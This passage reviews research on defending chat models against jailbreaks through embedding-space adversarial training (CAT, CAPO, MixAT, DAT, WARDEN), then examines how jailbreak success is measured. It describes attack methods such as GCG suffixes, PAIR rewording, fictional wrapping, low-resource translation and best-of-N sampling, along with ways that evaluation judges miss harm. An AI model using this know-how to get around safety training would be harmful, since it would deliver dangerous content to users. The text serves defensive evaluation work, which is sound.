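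Token-level attacks such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) add a string of tokens to the request and use the model's gradients to choose them. Prompt-level attacks reword the whole request. PAIR and TAP use another language model to reword it, PAP uses persuasive paraphrases, and AutoDAN uses a genetic search.

### How CAT and CAPO train a chat model

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, asked whether training on shifted embeddings protects a chat model against attacks made of real tokens. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses harmful requests that each come with a harmful reply. The safe reply is always "Sorry, I can't do that." For a request x with token embeddings E(x), CAT looks for the shift that makes the harmful reply most likely:

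δ* = argmax of log p(harmful reply | E(x) + δ), with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for every token i.

The search takes ten gradient steps. For the chat model Zephyr-7B, ε is 7.5% of the average length of a token embedding, so the shifted vectors generally match no token. Training then minimizes the average of

−log p(safe reply | E(x) + δ*) + log p(harmful reply | E(x) + δ*) − log p(normal reply | harmless request).

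The term for the safe reply teaches the model to refuse under attack, and the term for the harmful reply makes that reply less likely. The last term uses ordinary conversations to keep the model from refusing everything. The logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, so the harmful-reply term tended to dominate training, and models trained too far on it stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore give almost no reward for further progress on the first two terms beyond set thresholds.

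Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original version, p₀, which sees the request without any shift:

h = log [p(safe | E(x) + δ*) / p₀(safe | x)] − log [p(harmful | E(x) + δ*) / p₀(harmful | x)].

CAPO minimizes (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, which means the odds of the safe reply over the harmful one should be e², or about 7.4, times as high under attack as in the original model without an attack. The loss penalizes overshooting this target as much as falling short, so training puts less pressure on the model to refuse everything.

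### What the shortcut saves

R2D2, an earlier method, trains on token strings from GCG. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes through the model for R2D2 to update one adversarial example, compared with 20 for CAT. Over all of training, R2D2 needs about 708 times as many passes as CAT and 299 times as many as CAPO, partly because it trains for longer and uses larger batches.

The saving in money is smaller. *MixAT* (2025), which proposes a successor to CAT, estimates that training Zephyr-7B costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

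The search for shifts still takes a lot of computation. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, studied latent adversarial training (LAT), which shifts a model's internal vectors instead of its token embeddings. They estimate that eight search steps take about two thirds of the computation. For classifiers built on large language models, they reduced the computation per training step by 29.6% on average by searching on a pruned copy of the model and training very few parameters, with a moderate loss of robustness.

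### The 2024 results

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They attacked each model with 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and also asked it 40 harmless questions phrased in the same style.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
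| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Llama2-7B | None | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Llama2-7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
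| Zephyr-7B | None | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

(The paper's table labels the Zephyr row CAPO, but its text and its list of settings identify the model as CAT. The text also gives R2D2's rate under PAIR as 40%.)

GCG's success rate fell sharply on every model. The shifts caused this drop. CAPO-style training without them left the rate within 2.5 percentage points of the original on the two models tested. Results under PAIR were much less consistent, and Mistral-7B still gave harmful replies to 77.5% of the requests.

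R2D2 scored perfectly under GCG but refused often, even when asked "Tell me a story", apparently because many harmful requests in its training data begin the same way. CAT seemed to avoid this problem on Zephyr-7B, but the 40 harmless questions were an easy test. The MixAT paper used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to reveal excessive refusal, and found that the released CAT version of Zephyr answered only 50.8% of them, compared with 98.8% for the undefended model.

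They also found the opposite ranking under PAIR, which succeeded on 7.5% of requests against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. Two more runs of PAIR on the same CAT model gave 17.5% and 5%. With 40 requests and an attack that relies on random sampling, a single run is weak evidence of which of two partly robust models is better.

### Counting a request as broken if any attack succeeds

MixAT combines CAT with PAP's paraphrases. In half of the training batches, it paraphrases the harmful request and then shifts the embeddings of the paraphrase. In the other half, it shifts the embeddings of the original request, as CAT does. Training therefore covers embeddings near many wordings of a request. A variant called DualAT uses paraphrases and embedding shifts in separate batches.

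The paper's main measure is the "At Least One" attack success rate, which counts a request as broken if any attack in the suite succeeds on it. The separate success rates r₁, r₂ and so on only set limits on this worst-case rate:

largest r_j ≤ worst-case rate ≤ sum of all r_j (or 100%, if the sum is higher).

If four attacks each succeed on six of 40 requests, their average success rate is 15%. The worst-case rate, which counts every request on which at least one attack succeeds, is also 15% if all four succeed on the same six requests, but 60% if they succeed on 24 different ones.

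The next table shows how much this matters for Zephyr-7B. The suite contains the plain request, human-written jailbreaks and five automated attacks. The averages are calculated from the paper's separate rates.

| Training | Average of seven | Strongest single attack | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 21.1% | 65% | 77.5% |
| CAT (released model) | 20.0% | 42.5% | 70% |
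| Paraphrases only | 22.1% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| DualAT | 6.1% | 15% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 2.5% | 12.5% | 15% |
| MixAT with some GCG examples | 2.1% | 5% | 7.5% |

(The paper's text gives 12.5% instead of 15% for MixAT.)

The comparison with training on paraphrases alone is some of the clearest evidence that embedding shifts help against real tokens. Adding the shifts lowered GCG's success rate from 55% to 12.5% and the worst-case rate from 77.5% to 15%, even though MixAT had not trained on GCG's token strings. With shifts alone, a CAT model trained on MixAT's shorter schedule still had a worst-case rate of 75%, which fell to 22.5% when a tenth of the training batches used paraphrased requests.

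MixAT also beat CAT on larger models. Its worst-case attack success rate was 15% on Qwen2.5-14B and 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 92.5% and 82.5% for CAT. But models trained with MixAT often refused harmless requests. Llama3-8B answered 40% of those in XSTest after MixAT training, compared with 48.4% after CAT and 98% when undefended. Three MixAT runs on Zephyr-7B that differed only in random seed produced models that answered between 62.8% and 88.4%.

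The worst-case rate is also noisy for models that are only partly robust. Three runs of the same five attacks gave 70%, 40% and 55% for the released CAT model and 12.5%, 17.5% and 15% for MixAT. On 240 requests, without the slow GCG attack, the rates were 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT.

MixAT generates new adversarial examples during training. Preparing all the examples in advance on the undefended model doubled Zephyr-7B's worst-case rate from 12.5% to 25% and raised Llama3-8B's from 25% to 52.5%. Saved examples therefore work poorly for training as well as for testing, probably because the model changes while the examples stay the same.

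### A new attack and a distribution gap

A worst-case rate covers only the attacks in the suite, so adding one can change it completely. Hu and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop CAT, tested embedding-trained models on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests. Their five attacks were GCG, PAIR, repeated tries of the plain request, best-of-N (which tries many random variants) and Inpainting, in which a diffusion language model writes the prompts. The results for Llama3-8B were:

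| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Inpainting | At least one succeeds | Without Inpainting (possible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 99–100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 13–17% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 15–25% |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 4–10% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 88% |
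| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 8–18% |

The last column applies the limits given above to the other four attacks, whose combined rate can't exceed the rate for all five. Without Inpainting, an evaluator would have found at most 17% of requests vulnerable under CAT, compared with 88% when it is included. MixAT with GCG examples had a worst-case rate of 77% here, compared with 15% on Llama3-8B in its developers' own tests, which used different requests and a different judge.

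Hu and colleagues attribute this to a distribution gap. Adversarial training finds damaging shifts around the prompts in a small training set, but it doesn't cover the many natural prompts that lie far from them. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion model to generate 1,600 varied prompts and then applies CAT's shifts to them. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of generated prompts per request from 1 to 16 lowered Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%.

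DAT has an advantage in this comparison because its training prompts come from the same method as the Inpainting attack. The synonym-based defenses in the benchmark of eleven had a similar advantage when they used the attacker's word list. On the other four attacks alone, MixAT with GCG examples could be the most robust of these models, and DAT might do no better than CAT. An attack that writes natural prompts by a different method would test more fairly whether DAT closes the gap in general.

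The CAT model in this comparison also differs from the original. Hu and colleagues changed the term that preserves ordinary behavior, removed the loss thresholds, and limited the shifts only by the number of steps. Their results therefore apply more to the general approach than to the models released in 2024.

The experiment does add evidence that shifts help. Training on the generated prompts alone left best-of-N with an 88% success rate, and adding the shifts reduced it to 0%. The shifts protected the model against random variants of a prompt, and the generated prompts protected it against different natural wordings.

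### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leave the shifts unchanged but alter how much each training example counts. CAT and CAPO average the losses equally, so a few badly handled requests can disappear among many easy ones. Zhang and colleagues' method, WARDEN, gives an example with loss L a weight proportional to

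exp(L / (λ + κ)).

The constant κ keeps the calculation stable, and λ adjusts during training. With losses of 1 and 3, the harder example gets 55% of the weight when λ + κ = 10 and 88% when λ + κ = 1.

The researchers retrained CAT and CAPO, took released MixAT models, and tested each with and without WARDEN on 40 HarmBench requests. The attacks were the plain request, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. Of WARDEN's two ways of setting λ, the table uses the one with the lower average attack success rate:

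| Model and method | Average attack success, before → with WARDEN | GCG success, before → with WARDEN | Harmless requests answered, before → with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5% → 3.9% | 22.5% → 12.5% | 90% → 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% → 12.1% | 22.5% → 5% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% → 5.6% | 32.5% → 17.5% | 100% → 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% → 20.6% | 55% → 27.5% | 97.5% → 95% |
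| Llama3-8B, CAT | 6.3% → 0% | 22.5% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
| Llama3-8B, MixAT | 3.1% → 1.3% | 12.5% → 5% | 90% → 100% |

WARDEN lowered attack success in all six cases, but partly because the models refused more requests. Zhang and colleagues describe Llama3-8B with CAT as the main exception to their finding that models remain useful. Usefulness fell even more for Zephyr-7B with CAPO, which answered fewer than half of the harmless requests with WARDEN.

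These rates look far lower than those in the other retests because the suite leaves out PAIR, TAP, PAP and Inpainting, and because the paper reports averages. Zhang and colleagues report an average rate of 5% for the released CAT version of Zephyr-7B. MixAT reports a worst-case rate of 70% for a released CAT version of Zephyr-7B, apparently the same model.

Zhang and colleagues' retest also did not reproduce one of the 2024 gains. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that CAT reduced GCG's success rate on Llama2-7B from 42.5% to 5%. In the retest, the success rate was 32.5% without a defense, 30% for the released CAT model and 32.5% for a retrained one. Differences in how the two groups ran GCG might explain this, but a weaker attack in 2026 is unlikely to be the cause because the undefended rates are fairly close.

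### What the in-context-learning theory proves

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, explain mathematically why training on shifted embeddings could protect against altered input. They study a much simpler system than a chat model, a transformer with linear attention that learns a regression rule from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains N pairs (x_i, y_i) with y_i = wᵀx_i, followed by a new input whose y value the model must predict. The rule w changes from prompt to prompt, and both w and the inputs come from normal distributions.

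An embedding matrix W turns each input x_i into a vector Wx_i. During training, an adversary shifts each example's vector by at most ε. At test time, another adversary shifts the last M inputs themselves, representing a string added to the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the model's prediction error under this test-time attack, and the bound falls as ε grows.

The two kinds of shift are related because, in a simplified calculation, shifting an input by d moves its embedding by Wd, whose length is at most σ_max‖d‖. Here σ_max is the largest singular value of W, the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. If σ_max is 2, training with ε = 1 covers every input shift of length 0.5 or less. Singular values that are neither very large nor very small are better under the theorem, so Fu and Wang added a penalty to CAT that pushes them closer together. They report that the modified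 method balances robustness and usefulness better than CAT in tests on six chat models with six attacks.

The theorem's inputs are continuous vectors, so it doesn't cover jumps between tokens, such as the one between "perfect" and "spotless" in the earlier example. It also concerns regression error, not harmful replies, and lowering the upper bound on that error doesn't guarantee that the error itself falls.

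### Three claims about robustness

Xhonneux and colleagues found that adversarially trained models resisted embedding shifts of the size used in training better than undefended models did. When the researchers removed the limit on the shifts, the attack succeeded against every model. This training therefore does not stop someone who can run an open model on their own computer, because they can shift its embeddings directly.

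The unlimited attack succeeded, so one of the warning signs of masked gradients listed earlier is also absent. But this doesn't prove that gradients guide a search over tokens equally well.

Several groups found large reductions in GCG's success rate against embedding-trained chat models, and comparisons of training with and without embedding shifts make it likely that the shifts caused much of the improvement. Most of the evidence comes from models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the results for Llama2-7B conflict. The evidence is also weaker for attacks that reword the whole request, which can move a prompt much farther than any shift in training.

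Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and they suggest using embedding attacks, which take less compute, to estimate robustness to token attacks. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was computed from only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO.

Xhonneux and colleagues ran a published attack that is described as adaptive in its name. It succeeded on every request against undefended Phi-3-Mini and on none against the three defended models they tried. But they used its developers' published commands, so the attack was not adapted to CAT or CAPO. Inpainting broke most of the embedding-trained models, though it wasn't designed for any of them.

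The main tests of CAT, CAPO, MixAT, DAT and WARDEN used existing attacks. GCG measures its progress by the probability of one chosen harmful reply, and CAT's training lowers the probability of such replies. GCG could therefore get a poor signal even when the model would still give other harmful replies. Tramèr and colleagues' consistency check is designed to detect this problem, and an adaptive evaluation of these models would have to rule it out. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defenses, most with success rates above 90%.

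## Fluency limits, compute budgets and automated judges in tests of chat models

Evaluators can restrict attacks on chat models by requiring prompts to resemble ordinary writing or by capping an attack's computation. They also decide how many replies to collect and which program judges them. These choices can change an attack's success rate by tens of percentage points, and some can reverse the ranking of two attacks or two models.

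### A fluency limit built from word pairs

GCG and similar attacks often produce gibberish, which a provider could block by rejecting improbable text. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, made such a limit part of the rules for comparing attacks. Their N-gram model estimates how likely each token is, given the N − 1 tokens before it. They set N to 2 and counted pairs of tokens in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. If C is the number of occurrences,

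P(w_n | w_(n−1)) = C(w_(n−1), w_n) / C(w_(n−1)).

A window of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

PPL = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7).

The model adds 1 to the count of every pair, because a pair with a count of zero would make the perplexity infinite.

Suppose each of the seven token pairs in a window has a probability of one in 1,000, which gives a perplexity of 1,000. An attack then replaces one of them with a pair that never occurs in the counted text, although its first token occurs a billion times. The new pair has a probability of about one in a billion, and the perplexity rises to (1,000⁶ × 10⁹)^(1/7), or about 7,200. Two such pairs raise it to about 51,800.

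The limit is 38,276, so the window with one unseen pair passes and the window with two fails. Boreiko and colleagues chose this value because 99.9% of windows from ordinary text fall below it. In a separate collection of instructions, 99.9% of 27,630 complete prompts also passed, but none of the 95 GCG strings they tried did. Every window of a prompt must pass, so a long, fluent request can't compensate for a short stretch of gibberish. Longer token sequences worked less well than pairs because many that occur in ordinary text are also missing from the counts.

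### How adapting the attacks restored the ranking

Boreiko and colleagues attacked ten open chat models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 300 HarmBench requests. They first ran the attacks without the limit, then discarded every prompt that broke it. Finally, they adapted each attack to search only for prompts within the limit. Two of the five attacks are new here. PRS changes a string of tokens at random and keeps the changes that help, and BEAST builds its string with a beam search. The average attack success rates were:

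| Attack | No limit | Limit, attack unchanged | Limit, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper gives GCG's average in the middle column as 9%, but that is the sum of the ten models' rates. Their mean is about 1%.)

The two strongest attacks become the two weakest under the limit, but adapting the attacks to it restores the original order. Most of the apparent protection came from testing attacks that were not designed to stay within the limit.

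The limit still gave some protection against the adapted attack. On Llama2-7B, the adapted version of PRS succeeded on 63% of requests, compared with 82% for the original without a limit. A stricter limit kept PRS's success rate to about 25% or less in a test with 50 requests, but a provider using it would also reject about 5% of ordinary text.

### What the limit leaves unchecked

The perplexity limit works much like the grammar checker in TFAdjusted. Both reject odd combinations of neighboring words, but an attack can satisfy either without producing sensible text. Adapted PRS had a median perplexity of 36,045 on Llama2-7B, just under the limit, compared with about 12 million for the original attack. One of the adapted strings in the paper consists mostly of common English words but is still nonsense.

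Counts of token pairs also can't show whether a prompt's request has changed, and the study did not test whether people found the prompts acceptable. For a chat service, human acceptance matters mainly if a moderator reviews the conversations.

How often the limit rejects requests also depends on their language. It rejected one of the 300 requests in English, but 29.0% when they were translated into German and 68.7% in Finnish. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean, possibly because the tokenizer splits those scripts into small pieces that often occur together.

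PAIR already writes fluent prompts, so the limit hardly affects it. The same is probably true of Inpainting, the attack that broke most of the embedding-trained models described earlier.

### Counting the attacker's compute

The query budgets used for classifiers don't count helper models or gradient calculations. Boreiko and colleagues instead count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps. They estimate two operations per parameter for each input or output token, so a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 8.4 trillion operations to process 600 tokens. Calculating gradients adds twice that number.

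A compute budget, like a query budget, can make a model look more robust than it is. Boreiko and colleagues compared their fluency limit with one based on Llama2-7B's own perplexity. Adapted PRS succeeded on 62% of 50 requests under either limit, but the median attack took 4.5 times as much compute under the second. An evaluator whose budget fell between the two medians could conclude that the second limit was much safer, although it only increased the compute needed for the search.

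The count leaves out the work of writing or computing the prompts that PRS and AutoDAN start from, and a jailbreak copied from a website would add nothing to it. The attacks also stop under different rules. For PRS, the researchers judged replies from up to ten points in the search, while GCG normally produces a single reply at the end. Some of PRS's large lead could come from these extra chances.

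### One reply or fifty

Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful reply the next time. If each reply has an independent chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply among K is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If an attack has a 2% chance of succeeding on each independently sampled reply, the chance that at least one of 50 replies succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An evaluator who collects one reply per request would report a success rate of about 2% for the same model and prompts.

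The 64% figure holds only if every request has the same 2% chance of success on each reply. If a fifth of the requests have a 10% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 2%, but 50 replies per request produce a success on only about 20% of requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore uses a Beta distribution to model how the chance varies between requests when it predicts success rates for large numbers of replies.

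Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured the effect on 100 HarmBench requests. Their results for GCG were:

| Model | Success with 1 reply | Success with 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 6% | 37% |

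The last two models have extra defenses. Circuit Breakers trains a model to produce incoherent text when it would otherwise comply with a harmful request, and deep alignment trains it to return to refusing after it has begun to comply. Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 with one reply per request and less robust with 50. The requests must differ greatly in difficulty. If every request had the same 32% chance of getting a harmful reply from Llama 3.1, 50 replies would almost always include one, but the measured rate was 65%.

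Extra replies take little compute compared with a longer search. One GCG step against Llama 3.1 uses as much compute as 92 replies of 256 tokens. Moving some compute from the search to extra replies, with the total held constant, raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. A report should therefore state how much compute an attack used for search and how much for replies, as well as the total. Beyer and colleagues count one evaluated reply per request for GCG and BEAST, up to 90 for PAIR and up to 10,000 for Best-of-N.

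*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that such differences can reverse a ranking. It compared DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional scenario, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. On Vicuna-7B, the rewriting attack led by 32 points when it could collect up to 25 replies and DeepInception only one. When each could collect at most five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The second test also ran one rewriting search instead of five separate ones, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

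Evaluators also have to decide how to combine the results of repeated attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, which measures how reliable an attack is. A prompt with a 90% chance of success per attempt would almost certainly succeed at least once in 50 attempts, but would succeed in all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

Temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, matters most when there are many replies. Beyer and colleagues sent Llama 3.1 the requests without any attack. With one reply, 12% succeeded at temperatures of both 0.7 and 1.0. With 1,000 replies, 61% succeeded at 0.7 and 71% at 1.0. Well above 1.0, the success rate fell sharply because the replies became incoherent. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single reply matched the result from several replies 98.7% of the time when the model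 always chose the most likely token, but only 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0.

### Replies that only look harmful

Early studies often counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that existing evaluation methods greatly overstated success compared with human judgment. It attributed this to jailbreaks tending to make a model less capable while getting past its safety training. The model may agree to help and then write nothing useful.

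The StrongREJECT judge gives refusals a score of 0. It rates other replies from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) they are, then calculates the score as (s + c − 2) / 8. A vague reply that gets a 2 for both ratings has a score of 0.25, below the 0.5 cutoff that later studies commonly use.

Nguyen and colleagues show that an attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. One of their attacks translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong, and translates the replies back. Across three models, its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 62.7% under a trained classifier and 2.7% under a language model that followed StrongREJECT's criteria. In 31 of 50 replies, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. For DeepInception, another attack, the classifier was the strictest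 judge, with a success rate of 0% against 37.3% under StrongREJECT's criteria. The study has no human labels to show which judge was right.

### How accurate the judges are

Two 2026 studies that used human labels appear to conflict on how accurate automated judges are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of 400 and 330 replies. The best one, JADES, divides each request into smaller questions and scores the answers. It agreed with people on 92.3% and 95.2% of the replies, although its developers had also created the first set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four judges were on average only slightly better than chance.

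Much of the difference probably comes from which replies people labeled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. Its accuracy figures therefore don't describe how judges perform on all replies. But an attack's success rate is based on flagged replies, and by the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the 6,642 were harmful (22%, though the paper gives the share as 78%). Correcting for such errors moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful in one comparison.

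When successful attacks are rare, even an accurate judge can report many false successes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and misses 10% of harmful ones. If 2% of a defended model's replies are harmful, the judge flags 6.7% of all replies, and only about a quarter of those are harmful. Collecting more replies to each request makes a false success more likely. If all 50 replies to a request are harmless and the judge's errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one.

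Beyer and colleagues had people label 400 flagged replies to check whether the judge's false alarms explained their results. After correction, GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 still rose from 25% with one reply to 62% with 50. Many requests had several flagged replies, which were less likely to all be false alarms, but the correction for 50 replies may be too small if a judge makes the same mistake repeatedly on one request. The reported precision for single replies was 59%, which would reduce the uncorrected single-reply success rate from 32% to 19%, so the corrected 25% implies a precision closer to 79%.

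Automated judges can also understate how often attacks succeed. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge missed 26 harmful replies out of 270 and wrongly flagged only about 10. Boreiko and colleagues labeled 2,000 replies and found that the HarmBench judge, which they used for their main results, missed 18% of the harmful ones, while JailbreakBench's judge missed 42%. The judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, mostly erred in the other direction. People checked 500 replies and found 43 that it had wrongly flagged and 3 harmful ones that it had missed.

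A defense can change a judge's error rates by changing how a model writes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a different writing style could raise the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. In *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), apologetic wording alone shifted judges' preferences about which source was safer by up to 98%. CAT trains chat models to answer harmful requests with an apology, so a judge might miss the harm in a reply that apologizes and then complies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test adversarially trained models and lists this as a gap.

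Using several judges helps only partly. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels agreed better with people but remained sensitive to wording. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), judges' verdicts on the same replies were only moderately correlated. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that on some kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but often wrong.

### What a comparable report includes

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare mismatched success rates to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under one treatment against three-year survival under another. More test cases would not fix that comparison, because the two numbers measure different things. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) adds that inconsistent procedures force researchers to rerun earlier work under its exact setup. To compare a success rate with another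 one, readers need at least these details:

| Setting | What to report |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The requests and how many there were, the system prompt, and whether developers tuned the attack on the same requests |
| Attack compute | Total operations per request, including helper models, plus any ready-made material and the stopping rule |
| Samples | Replies per prompt and per request, and whether one success is enough |
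| Fluency limit | The measure, reference text, window and threshold, the share of ordinary prompts it rejects, and whether the attacks adapted to it |
| Judge | The model and version, its instructions and cutoff, and its error rates on replies from this test |
| Decoding | The temperature, other sampling settings and maximum reply length |

The report should also explain who or what picks the reply that counts. If a separate program selects one of 50 replies and the judge scores only that one, the success rate can't be higher than when the judge scores all 50, and it may be much lower.

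To compare an embedding-trained model with its undefended version, evaluators should have people label random samples of flagged and unflagged replies from each model. Beyer and colleagues and *A Coin Flip for Safety* labeled only flagged replies, which reveals replies the judge wrongly flagged as harmful but not the harmful replies it missed. If the judge misses more harmful replies from the defended model, the defense will look stronger than it is.
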